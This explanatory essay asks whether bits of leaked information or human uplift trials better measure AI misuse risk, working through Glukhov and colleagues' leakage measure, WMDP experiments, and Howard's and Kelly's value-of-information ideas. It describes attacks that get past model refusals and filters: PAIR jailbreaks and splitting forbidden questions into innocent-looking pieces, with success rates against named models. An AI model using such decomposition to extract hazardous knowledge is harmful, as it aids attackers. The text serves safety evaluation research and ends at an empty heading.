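# Whether bits of information are the right measure of misuse uplift from AI answers

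## What do bits and uplift measure?

Misuse uplift is the extra success an attacker gains from access to an AI system. An attacker here is someone who wants to use AI answers to cause harm. The systems are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. They can explain a laboratory technique or find a fault in software, and the companies that sell them try to keep a small part of that knowledge from people who would use it to do damage. Researchers have used two quite different methods to measure how well these efforts work.

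Some researchers measure how much information an AI's answers convey. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) record how strongly a questioner believes the right reply to a forbidden question before and after reading what the AI wrote, and turn the change into an amount of information. A leakage measure is any number for how much forbidden knowledge a set of answers conveys, and bits are its natural unit. Other researchers test how well people do with an AI's help. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners of "human uplift studies". Most of these studies give some participants access to an AI, withhold it from the rest, and compare how well the two groups do at a task.

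Both camps raise reasonable objections to the alternatives. Glukhov and colleagues point out that an attacker can assemble a dangerous answer from several harmless-looking ones, so checking each reply separately for forbidden content misses the danger. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), who ran a laboratory trial with novices, object in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that tests of biological knowledge leave out the hands-on skill that a procedure requires. They were referring to tests of AI models, but the objection applies equally to a leakage figure based on multiple-choice questions, because a person may know the answer and still fail to carry out the procedure in the laboratory.

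### Bits, belief and entropy

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) proposed measuring a message by the logarithm of the number of messages the sender could have chosen. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to J. W. Tukey. One bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If exactly one of sixteen equally likely options is right, one bit leaves eight options, a second leaves four, a third leaves two, and a fourth identifies the right one. In general, it takes log₂ N bits to pick one out of N equally likely options. Shannon's example was a teletype machine with 32 symbols, each of which carries five bits.

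The same arithmetic works for beliefs. A prior belief is the probability a person assigns to a claim before reading an answer, and a posterior belief is the probability they assign afterwards. With sixteen equally likely options, the prior belief in the right one is 1/16. A hint that correctly rules out twelve of the others raises it to 1/4, so the gain is log₂(posterior/prior) = log₂(4) = 2 bits. If a bad answer instead lowers belief in the right option from 1/16 to 1/64, the gain is −2 bits.

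People seldom find all their options equally likely, and entropy extends the count to that case. It is the average number of bits that a person still lacks:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the options and p is the probability of each. Sixteen equally likely options have an entropy of 4 bits, the most that sixteen options can have. Someone who gives one option a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over the other fifteen has an entropy of about 2.95 bits. Complete certainty brings it to zero, and that includes complete certainty about the wrong option, because entropy measures how unsure a person is and takes no account of whether the person is right.

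Mutual information is the average number of bits that one variable, such as an AI's answer, gives about another, such as the correct method. To find it, take the entropy before the answer and subtract the average entropy that remains after it. Imagine an AI that refuses three times in four, whichever option is right, and otherwise names the right one. A refusal leaves all 4 bits of uncertainty in place and a named option leaves none, so on average 3 bits remain, and the mutual information is 1 bit. No single answer delivers that one bit: a quarter of the answers deliver four and the rest deliver nothing. Shannon showed that learning one variable never raises the average uncertainty about another. Mutual information therefore cannot fall below zero, although a single unlucky answer can still mislead. (The result assumes that the reader's probabilities are the true ones, which is a lot to ask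 of an amateur.)

None of these quantities depends on what the options are about. Shannon called the "semantic aspects of communication" irrelevant to the engineering problem. That is reasonable for a telephone company, but to measure danger, somebody has to supply the meaning by deciding which question counts as forbidden, what the possible replies to it are, and what the attacker believed beforehand. The number of bits depends on each of these choices. Glukhov and colleagues account for the attacker's prior belief by comparing what the attacker believes after reading the answers with what the same attacker could work out alone. Their method therefore measures marginal risk, the risk that the AI adds.

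### Uplift and the comparison group

Uplift is the change in task success caused by access to the AI, compared with what the same people could do with their other resources. It can't be measured directly in one person, because nobody can learn a task for the first time twice, once with the AI and once without. Researchers therefore randomly assign participants to a group with the AI or a comparison group without it, and use the comparison group's results to estimate how the AI group would have done without the AI.

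Uplift is commonly reported either as the difference between the success rates with and without the AI or as a risk ratio, which is the rate with the AI divided by the rate without it. If 30 of 100 people finish the task with the AI and 20 of 100 finish it without, the difference is 10 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5. (The term comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness; here the "risk" is that the person succeeds.) The two measures can leave very different impressions when success is rare. If 3 people in 1,000 succeed with the AI and 2 in 1,000 without, the risk ratio is still 1.5, but the difference is only 0.1 percentage points. Estimating the number of additional successes requires the difference and a guess at how many people will try. Over 10,000 attempts, a difference of 0.1 percentage points means ten more successes.

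A risk ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a ratio below 1 means that people did worse with it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the word "uplift" because it implies an improvement that a trial may not find. It also documents how loosely organisations use the term. RAND, an American research institute, has applied it to any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, has tied it to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the change in performance from one model version to another, which doesn't involve human performance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says bluntly that the notion "is not well defined", and proposes recording success at several points along a procedure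 instead of giving one yes-or-no verdict. That is sensible, but an uplift figure still means little unless the reader knows who attempted which task, which system they used, and what the comparison group had to work with.

That last item can greatly change the answer. Suppose that 5 per cent of people complete some task with no help, 20 per cent with an ordinary internet connection, and 24 per cent with the internet and an AI. Compared with no help, the AI seems to multiply success by 4.8. Compared with the internet alone, the multiple is 1.2. An attacker already has a web browser, so the second figure describes what the AI changed, while the first includes the benefit of facts that any search engine would have found. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, quotes RAND's definition, which measures performance relative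 to "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues let the comparison group use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, but blocked language models on the participants' laptops and on the network.

It is getting harder to keep people in such a group from using AI. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating than in a drug trial, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. It is also unclear what "ordinary" means once AI tools are part of everyday software and anyone can download a capable model. A comparison group with the internet but no AI isolates the effect of AI in general, but not what one new model adds to the models an attacker already has. A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about that added effect.

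### A telescope mirror with sixteen routes

A harmless example makes it possible to put the two measures side by side. An amateur astronomer wants to make a telescope mirror and has read about sixteen routes, a route being one of the candidate methods by which a goal might be reached. Only one of them works with the parts at hand, and the amateur has no idea which. Even with the right route, the project needs materials that may be impossible to get, and enough skill to grind glass to the right curve without spoiling it. If the amateur picks one route and tries once, then

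P(success) = P(right route) × P(materials) × P(execution)

If the chance of picking the right route is 1/16, the chance of getting the materials is 0.5, and the chance of carrying out the work properly is 0.2, their product is 0.00625, or about 0.6 per cent.

Now let an AI answer one question for the amateur. The table shows three invented answers, each of which improves a different factor.

| What the AI's answer provides | Bits about the route | P(right route) | P(materials) | P(execution) | P(success) | Risk ratio |
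|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no AI) | 0 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6% | – |
| The name of the right route | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 16 |
| A supplier for the missing materials | 0 | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1% | 1.6 |
| Coaching on how to grind the glass | 0 | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25% | 2 |

When the AI names the route, the two measures agree. The answer conveys four bits by cutting sixteen possibilities to one, and success becomes sixteen times as likely. The coaching doubles the amateur's chance of success, but it scores zero bits on a leakage measure that concerns the choice of route.

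A defender of bits could reply that coaching is information too, and that Shannon's mathematics doesn't restrict the options to routes. One could list suppliers, or ways to hold and press the glass, and measure how far the AI's answer narrows each list. This looks feasible for suppliers, but it is doubtful that anyone could list the grinding techniques, or that an amateur who picked the right one could carry it out. So an answer can raise the first factor, which bits can describe, or the other two, which bits may not be able to describe. The main issue between the two measures is how much of the danger in real AI answers comes from raising the first factor and how much from raising the other two.

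Treating the three factors as independent is a substantial simplification. Suppose one amateur in five is a practised glassworker who never spoils a mirror, while the other four always do. Average execution is still 0.2. Suppose also that the glassworkers pick the right route one time in four and the others one time in sixty-four, so the average is still 1/16. The overall chance of success is now 1/5 × 1/4 × 1/2, or 2.5 per cent, which is four times the product of the three averages. If an AI tells everybody the right route, success rises to 10 per cent as before, but that is now a fourfold increase instead of a sixteenfold one, because the people able to make the mirror were already the most likely to pick the right route. Real attackers may well differ in this way, so the simple product is useful as an illustration but should not be used as a forecast.

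The choice of measure matters in practice because measuring leakage takes far less time and fewer people than measuring task success. Once somebody has written down a forbidden question and its correct reply, a computer can produce a leakage figure for every answer that an AI gives. Glukhov and colleagues needed no human participants to measure their version, which they call impermissible information leakage. They used a language model as the questioner and read off the probability it gave to the correct choice before and after the exchange. A trial of task success takes months. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a trial with 157 participants, ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Repeating such a trial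 for a new model also requires a new group of people, so it is, as one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues, "not a static benchmark that you can just rerun".

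## How has dangerous information in AI answers been measured in bits?

Most safety tests of language models judge one answer at a time. The tester sends a forbidden request, often as a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), and checks whether the reply contains forbidden material. Glukhov and colleagues use the example of fraud to show how a model can pass such tests and still help an attacker. A model may refuse to explain how to cheat an elderly person but answer questions about common types of fraud, or about how to show empathy, because most people who ask have good reasons. Someone who reads those answers together may learn much of what the model refused to explain.

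Checking single answers can also raise false alarms, because a jailbroken reply may contain a lot of forbidden material without helping anyone do anything. Glukhov and colleagues therefore look at whether the attacker reaches the forbidden conclusion, regardless of how each reply looks on its own.

Glukhov and colleagues compare the problem with the history of data privacy. Organisations used to protect people by deleting names from datasets, but a unique combination of ordinary details could still identify someone, especially to a reader with some background knowledge. Privacy researchers responded with differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much releasing data can add to any one person's risk. Glukhov and colleagues want AI safety to make a similar change, from inspecting each answer to limiting what someone can infer from all of them, so they needed a way to express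 that inference as a number.

### From accuracy to weighted bits

Glukhov and colleagues' measure, impermissible information leakage (IIL), needs a question with a known correct reply. The information to protect is which reply is correct. They reject accuracy, meaning whether the attacker picks the correct reply before and after the exchange, as too coarse a score. Suppose an attacker gives the correct option a 30 per cent chance and each of three others a little less, and so already picks the correct one. If the AI's answers raise that 30 per cent to 95 per cent, the attacker becomes nearly certain, but accuracy does not change.

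The logarithm of posterior over prior does register the change. Its weakness is that it treats all ninefold increases alike. A rise in belief from 0.1 to 0.9 scores log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, and so does a rise from 0.001 to 0.009. The first attacker is now fairly sure of the forbidden answer, while the second still gives it less than one chance in a hundred. Glukhov and colleagues fix this by multiplying the logarithm by the posterior belief:

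IIL = posterior × log₂(posterior / prior)

The rise to 0.9 now scores 2.85 bits, and the rise to 0.009 scores 0.03. The table gives these and some other invented cases.

| Belief before | Belief after | Log ratio (bits) | IIL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.17 | 2.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5.64 | 2.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | −1.32 | −0.13 |

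The weighting plays roughly the same role as the difference in success rates in a trial. Both ninefold increases have a risk ratio of 9 for picking the right answer, but one raises the chance of picking it by 80 percentage points and the other by only 0.8.

The last row shows that IIL can be negative when an answer misleads the attacker. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025), a paper on leaks from computer systems in general, defends negative scores for a single run of a system because they mean that the attacker would have done better to rely on the earlier belief. But the weighting in IIL keeps negative scores close to zero. From a prior of 0.25, no misleading answer can score below about −0.13 bits, and an answer that reduces the attacker's belief in the truth to zero scores exactly zero.

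Averaged over the answers an AI might give, IIL resembles mutual information, except that it sums the same expression over only the forbidden replies to the question instead of every possible reply. Suppose an attacker begins with four equally likely options and becomes certain of a wrong one. The sum over every reply is 2 bits, the same as if the attacker had become certain of the right one, but IIL is 0. Glukhov and colleagues prefer IIL's result because an AI company has no reason to prevent people from being confidently mistaken about a forbidden question.

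They favor IIL partly because it measures marginal risk. An AI that repeats what the attacker already believed leaks nothing, however alarming its words. They also argue that leakage can add up over answers, which would make it practical to limit the total by checking each exchange separately. Their theorem caps the average leakage of several exchanges at the sum of the caps on each one, plus a term for how the exchanges depend on each other. They say this term is zero if, for example, the AI's answers are deterministic.

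The claim about adding up doesn't hold for the scores of particular answers. Imagine four equally likely options, A to D, of which A is right. One hint rules out C and D, and another rules out B and C. Either hint alone raises belief in A from 25 to 50 per cent and scores 0.5 bits. Together they leave only A and score 2 bits, so adding the separate scores gives 1 bit, half the leakage. The plain log ratio gives one bit for each hint and two for both, so the discrepancy is a drawback of the weighting that separates 0.9 from 0.009. This matters because IIL is meant to detect attackers who combine harmless-looking pieces, and it does so only if someone scores the whole collection at once.

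### The experiment

Glukhov and colleagues needed forbidden questions with known answers, so they used WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about biology, chemistry and computer security. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the writers chose knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, borders on it or forms part of it, and they removed sensitive material.

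Glukhov and colleagues kept only the questions that at least one of two automatic safety filters rated unsafe. This left 126 questions in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in computer security. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on getting models to withhold hazardous knowledge, counts 1,273, 408 and 1,987 questions in the full sets, so the filters flagged more than two thirds of the chemistry questions but only about a tenth of the biology ones. In this experiment, "forbidden" therefore means that at least one filter rated the question unsafe, which may have little to do with how much harm an answer could do.

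The attackers were three small language models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so its probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D can serve as a measure of how strongly it favors each option. For each question, the small model had at most six exchanges with a larger model. The researchers then measured the small model's probabilities again, with the information it had gathered included.

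The four answering models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, a model trained with a method called DeRTa to refuse more reliably, and a copy of Llama given further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge (unlearning). Safety filters screened each exchange, and the small model received nothing if a filter flagged it. The researchers compared two ways of questioning. In one, the small model asked several innocent-looking questions and combined the answers. The other was PAIR, an existing jailbreak method in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it.

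Both methods extracted information despite the filters. Innocent-looking questions produced more leakage on average than PAIR across the answering models, set off the filters less often, and took less time. To check that the gains were more than changes in confidence, the researchers counted how often the small model moved from a wrong answer to the right one. The innocent-looking questions also did better on this measure.

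The table shows average IIL, with standard errors, from an October 2024 version of the paper. That version describes an earlier, smaller experiment, with two questioning models and no questions on computer security, so its averages give an idea of the amounts but are not results of the final experiment.

| Questioning model | Subject | Innocent-looking questions | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.43 ± 0.12 |
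| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Biology | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |

The scores are probably in bits, because a footnote about entropy in the final paper is consistent with base-2 logarithms. For scale, an attacker who starts with four equally likely options and ends up 67 per cent sure of the right one scores about 0.95, while one who ends up 35 per cent sure scores about 0.16. Glukhov and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage over PAIR in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Mistral in chemistry, where a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.32).

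The final experiment excluded questions on which the small model already gave one option a probability above roughly 97 per cent. The paper reports that such initial guesses are usually right, so the model usually had almost nothing to gain on these questions. An average over all 744 questions would therefore probably be lower than the reported averages.

Unlearning cut Llama's score on all the WMDP biology questions from 82 to 44 per cent, and on computer security from 56 to 30 per cent, where guessing would give 25. Yet Glukhov and colleagues report that innocent-looking questions worked about as well as before. The general knowledge that survived unlearning may have been enough to reach the forbidden answers, or the small model may have gained something just by working through each question in pieces, whatever the larger model replied. IIL can't distinguish these explanations because it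 counts the whole change in belief over the exchange as information from the answers.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, provide some indirect evidence for the first explanation. When a strong model did not refuse a question, splitting the question up gave worse results than asking it directly. They conclude that the gains on refused questions come from the strong model's answers. A more direct check would be to have the small model answer its own innocent-looking questions, and to subtract any resulting gain.

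### One question in numbers

In a biology example from Glukhov and colleagues, Mistral 7B at first assigned a probability of 10 per cent to the right option and 84 per cent to a wrong one. After asking its innocent-looking questions, it assigned 98.5 per cent to the right option. The log ratio is log₂(0.985/0.10), or 3.30 bits, and multiplying by 0.985 gives an IIL of 3.25 bits. With PAIR, the model ended at 80 per cent on the same question, for an IIL of 2.4 bits. The two results would count as identical under accuracy, since the model moved from a wrong choice to the right one in both cases.

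Mistral's score of 3.25 bits on a four-option question is higher than the two bits needed to pick one of four equally likely options because Mistral started with a high probability on the wrong answer. Its entropy at the start was at most about 0.85 bits. A human novice who gave each option 25 per cent, read the same answers and finished at the same 98.5 per cent would score only 1.95 bits, despite knowing as much at the end as Mistral did.

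### What the score leaves out

The two-bit limit for an even prior comes from the test's four-option format. With sixteen options, full disclosure of the same fact would score four bits. Real attackers usually don't have a list of options. Someone who could think of a thousand equally likely possibilities would gain about eight bits from seeing a list of four that included the right one, and only two more from learning which it was. The questioner in WMDP already has that list before the measurement starts, so the experiment measures only the last step of the search and leaves out the earlier part, which may be larger.

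The score's dependence on the attacker's prior belief is harder to judge. A final belief of 0.9 scores 0.76 bits if the attacker started at 0.5, 1.66 bits from 0.25, 2.85 bits from 0.1 and 5.84 bits from 0.01. A measure of marginal risk should behave this way to some extent, because an AI changes more when it informs a complete beginner than when it confirms an expert's suspicion. But both end up with the same belief, and the expert is more likely to be able to act on it. If people who don't know the answer also tend to lack practical skill, the highest scores will go to answers given to the people least able to use them.

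IIL can rank two answers in the wrong order even when all that matters is whether the attacker is right. In the table of invented cases, raising an attacker's belief in the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.5 scores 2.82 bits, while raising it from 0.25 to 1 scores only 2 bits. If each attacker's chance of acting on the correct answer equals their belief in it, the first attacker's chance rises by 49 percentage points to 50%, and the second's rises by 75 points to 100%. Weighting by the posterior corrects the worst cases of the plain log ratio, but the score still doesn't measure the chance of success.

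The experiment also uses a language model's probabilities in place of a person's beliefs, which adds uncertainty. A small model may already contain facts that a novice lacks, and it may be able to use a technical reply that a novice would not understand. It may also miss a hint that an experienced person would find obvious. Glukhov and colleagues warn that it is hard to compare their questioning models by information gained, since the models start with different abilities and different initial probabilities. Comparing a model with a person is harder still. It is unclear whether the substitution makes the leakage figures too high or too low.

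A correct choice doesn't always show knowledge, either. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous material out of training data, found that three language models could answer 405 WMDP biology questions, 31.81 per cent of the set, correctly from the answer options alone. This is a serious problem for using WMDP to measure what a model knows. It probably matters less for IIL, because clues in the options raise the prior as well as the posterior and so tend to shrink the measured gain.

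The gap between choosing an answer and completing a task is a more serious problem. WMDP's questions were meant to test knowledge close to the dangerous kind, and Li and colleagues say that models with a high score "are not necessarily unsafe", since they may be unable to combine what they know into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. They are more confident about low scores, which they take as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help. The same difference applies to a leakage figure based on WMDP. Very low leakage on a well-chosen set of questions would be fairly reassuring about those subjects, but high leakage would not show whether anyone could do anything with the answers.

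What the attacker could have found elsewhere also matters. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the biology they cover is easy to find online. In the experiment, the prior came from what a small model could recall without a search engine. The resulting marginal risk may therefore be inflated, as uplift can be when it is measured against people with no help at all. Researchers could correct for this without changing the formula by letting the questioner search the web before they record its prior. The score would then count only what the AI added to the search.

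### Later work

Later researchers seem to have studied this threat more readily than they have measured it in bits. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) also studies what an adversary can infer from harmless outputs, but there the adversary tries to guess the secret answer to a yes-or-no question about text the model has been given. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) counts bits, but these determine how many queries it takes to attack a model, not how much forbidden knowledge a person gains.

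Brown and colleagues come closest to a direct reply. They accept that attackers can combine innocent-looking questions, but object that earlier experiments, including the one by Glukhov and colleagues, either used questions that leading models answer without refusing or needed people to check the results. In their test, two safety-trained models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered more than 99.9 per cent of WMDP questions, so an attacker could ask such questions directly. The objection is fair, but it doesn't fully apply to the final experiment of Glukhov and colleagues, who chose questions that their filters would have blocked.

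Brown and colleagues also report that scores on WMDP biology are only weakly related to a model's general ability in biology. Across ten models the rank correlation was 0.11, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models in the same order. To build a replacement, they had a model rewrite WMDP questions to be harder and more harmful. They kept only questions that weak models got wrong, that a safety-trained model refused, and that several strong, unrestricted models answered the same way. About 1 per cent of the 4,800 candidates met all three conditions, leaving 50 biology questions. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.94 with general ability, although part of that improvement must come from selecting questions that weak models fail and strong models agree on.

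Their score, "misuse uplift", is measured in percentage points rather than bits. It is the share of questions that an attacker answers correctly with a strong model's help, minus the share that a weak, unrestricted model answers correctly alone. When they put the 50 questions directly to GPT-5, it answered 1.3 per cent correctly because it refused nearly all of them. The best jailbreak raised this to 18.7 per cent, and an improved version of the innocent-looking approach raised it to 50.6 per cent. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same indirect approach reached 65.6 per cent, which was no better than the 67.3 per cent from a simple jailbreak.

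A difference in percentages is easier to interpret than IIL, and the baseline is more realistic, since attackers can download a weak model. But the difference discards information about confidence, which is why Glukhov and colleagues rejected accuracy. Brown and colleagues count an option as correct if the strong models agree on it, which is a weaker standard than WMDP's review by two experts. Their "uplift" is still the share of multiple-choice questions that a language model gets right, so it is closer to a leakage measure than to a trial in which people attempt a task.

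## Why can a few bits help more than many?

"Information Value Theory", a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, a professor of engineering at Stanford University, is an early account of why bits don't measure how useful information is (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). Howard pointed out that Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. If losing everything on the stock market is exactly as likely as having whale steak for supper, news of either event carries the same number of bits. He wrote that most attempts to use Shannon's theory outside communications had "come to grief". He argued that no theory that considers only probabilities could describe how much an uncertainty matters to someone who has to make a decision.

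Howard proposed measuring the value of information instead, meaning how much better a decision-maker expects to do with a piece of information than without it. This value is the average result when the decision-maker takes the best action for each message that might arrive, minus the average result of the best action chosen without the information.

His example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in millions of dollars, say), and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. The company wins only if it bids less than the rival. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28. Learning only its own cost before bidding would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, while learning only the rival's bid would raise it by 27/96.

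Rounded to the nearest thousandth, the company's cost has about 1,000 possible values and the rival's bid has about 2,000, so it takes about ten bits to reveal the cost and eleven to reveal the bid. Yet knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much. Howard explains that a company that knows the rival's bid can control whether it wins, whereas knowing its own cost only keeps it out of contracts that would lose money. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values.

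### One attempt or many

The same is true when all the bits concern one question. Suppose the amateur with sixteen possible routes to a telescope mirror receives four hints, each of which halves the number of routes that remain. The table gives the chance of finding the right route within one attempt and within four, and the average number of attempts needed if there is no limit.

| Bits about the route | Routes left | Chance with one attempt | Added by the latest bit | Chance with four attempts | Average attempts with no limit |
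|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1/16 | – | 1/4 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

With one attempt, every bit doubles the chance of choosing the right route, but the first adds only 1/16 and the last adds 1/2. If the chances of getting the materials and grinding the glass properly stay at 0.5 and 0.2, the first bit raises overall success from 0.6 to 1.25 per cent, and the last raises it from 5 to 10 per cent. The hints could come in any order, and whichever came last would add 1/2. One more bit therefore adds eight times as much to the chance of success for an amateur who has already narrowed the field to two routes as it does for a complete beginner.

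IIL does well on these single steps because its scores of 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 bit are always twice the chance that the step adds. This ratio does not hold when one answer covers several steps. Telling a beginner the right route, for example, scores 4 bits but adds only 15/16 to the chance.

Now suppose the amateur can try a route in an afternoon, and a failure shows that the route was wrong. Without help, the amateur finds the right one after 8.5 attempts on average and after sixteen at worst. All four bits together save an average of seven and a half afternoons, but the amateur would have found the route anyway. The order of importance also reverses, since the first bit now saves four attempts on average and the last saves half an attempt. If the amateur has only four attempts, the first two bits raise the chance of success from 1/4 to 1, and the other two add nothing.

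The four bits save only a week of afternoons if one failure is enough to rule out a route. But if the amateur spoils four mirrors in five even on the right route, a spoiled mirror is weak evidence that the route was wrong. Working through all sixteen routes repeatedly until one succeeds then takes 72.5 attempts on average, against five for someone who knows the route, so the same four bits save more than two months of afternoons. Their value therefore depends on how much time or money each attempt takes, how many attempts are made and how skilled the person is, none of which is included in a leakage figure.

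### Who chooses the variable?

A long message may help less than any of these hints. At five bits a character, the rate of Shannon's teletype, an optics textbook of 600,000 characters carries three million bits. If everything in it is equally true of all sixteen routes, an amateur who reads it still has one chance in sixteen of picking the right one. Bergstrom and Lachmann make the general complaint in *The fitness value of information* (2018) that entropy and mutual information "do not distinguish between relevant and irrelevant information".

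Defenders of leakage measures have a good reply to the textbook example. Three million bits is the length of the book. The mutual information between the book and the right route is zero, so the book's leakage about the route is also zero. Glukhov and colleagues define IIL this way, as information about the reply to one forbidden question, so background doesn't count, however much of it there is. On this view, the textbook example measures the wrong variable, and bits are still a good unit for measuring the right one.

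In the doubling table, though, every bit is about the right variable, and the bits still differ in value. The reply also requires someone to choose the variable. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2015) use mutual information in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, yet they call the choice of which signal to measure, and about what, "essentially arbitrary". In a safety test, the tester makes that choice and will naturally pick what experts regard as the secret, but the attacker may be short of something else, such as a supplier.

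If the variable is widened to include suppliers and grinding techniques, it again becomes hard to list everything that matters. The list would leave out tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or demonstration and can't fully put into words. The list would also differ from one attacker to the next, and a good list for a dangerous subject would itself be hazardous.

An answer can also add to the list, as when the AI suggests a seventeenth route that the amateur had never thought of. If the tester sets the amateur's prior for that route to zero, log₂(posterior/prior) has no finite value. The tester can assign a small prior instead, but the score then depends on the number chosen, and nothing about the amateur determines that number. Full disclosure scores about 10 bits with a prior of one in a thousand and about 20 with a prior of one in a million.

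The reply seems to work where experts agree on a short list of missing facts and attackers already know the possibilities. It works much less well where coming up with the possibilities is most of the job.

### When information is worth exactly its bits

In some situations, the value of information equals the number of bits. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, each result gives the gambler one bit, and he doubles his money each time by staking everything on the game.

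If the wire is sometimes wrong, staking everything still gives the highest average winnings, but sooner or later a wrong tip ruins him. Kelly's gambler instead maximises the long-run growth rate of his money,

G = lim (1/N) log₂(V_N / V₀)

where V₀ is his starting capital, V_N is his capital after N bets, and the limit is taken as N grows. Let q be the probability that the wire is right and p the probability that it is wrong. His best policy is to stake the fraction q − p of his money each time, which gives

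G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

This is exactly the mutual information between the tip and the result. A wire that is right nine times in ten carries 0.53 bits a game. The gambler stakes 80 per cent of his money on each game, and in the long run his capital grows by about 44 per cent a game.

Bergstrom and Lachmann found the same equality in a model of evolution. Each organism lives for a year, must commit early to one of several forms, and survives to reproduce only if its form suits that year's environment. All organisms face the same environment, so a lineage that always produced one form would die out in the first year that didn't suit it. Natural selection favors lineages that spread their offspring over several forms, much as Kelly's gambler holds back part of his money. A cue about the coming environment raises such a lineage's growth rate, measured in doublings per generation, by exactly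 the mutual information between the cue and the environment. This increase doesn't depend on how many offspring a well-matched organism leaves.

Their simplest illustration has ten equally likely environments. Without a cue, one organism in ten survives. One bit cuts the possible environments to five, and one in five survives. This is the same doubling as in the mirror-maker example, but here it compounds over generations, so it makes sense to value every doubling equally.

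The equality holds only if the organisms hedge, both with the cue and without it. When the wrong form isn't fatal, it may be best to produce the same form every year. For example, there might be two equally likely kinds of year and two forms, each suited to one of them. In the wrong year, one form leaves 65 per cent as many offspring as a well-matched organism and the other leaves 35 per cent. By Bergstrom and Lachmann's formulas, a lineage without a forecast does best to produce only the hardier form. A perfect forecast carries one bit but adds only about 0.31 doublings per generation. A vague forecast that never changed the choice of form would add nothing. Bergstrom and Lachmann also prove that the gain can never exceed the bits, whatever the payoffs.

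Bits can also measure the value of information outside betting and breeding. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) considers a decision-maker who has to state a probability for every possible outcome and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurs. The value of prediction is then the mutual information between what the decision-maker observes and what remains hidden. For other decisions, the payoffs have to be accounted for separately. *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (Belavkin, 2014) describes a theory, developed by Stratonovich and Grishanin in the 1960s, for finding the best expected payoff a decision-maker could achieve with at most a given number of bits.

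Kelly noted that his result requires the gambler to be able to reinvest his winnings and vary how much he stakes on each outcome. He also gave a case where the result fails, in which the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but doesn't let him reinvest what he wins. He should then put the whole dollar on whichever outcome has the highest expected return, and bits no longer measure what the wire is worth to him. A perfect wire carries one bit a game and earns him a dollar a week. A wire that is right three times in four carries only 0.19 bits a game but earns him 50 cents a week on average.

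Most people planning a serious attack are more like the man with one dollar, because they can't reinvest the proceeds of one attempt in a thousand more. If each route needs a full set of materials, they can't split their effort evenly across sixteen routes. A single success may do all the harm they intended, and they may be arrested after one failure. Counting many attackers together doesn't restore the equality, because separate attackers' successes add up rather than compound. High-volume crime is probably the closest fit to the case Kelly had in mind, since a gang that sends thousands of fraudulent messages can divide its effort among several scripts and spend this month's takings on next month's messages.

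### Fewer bits and a better decision

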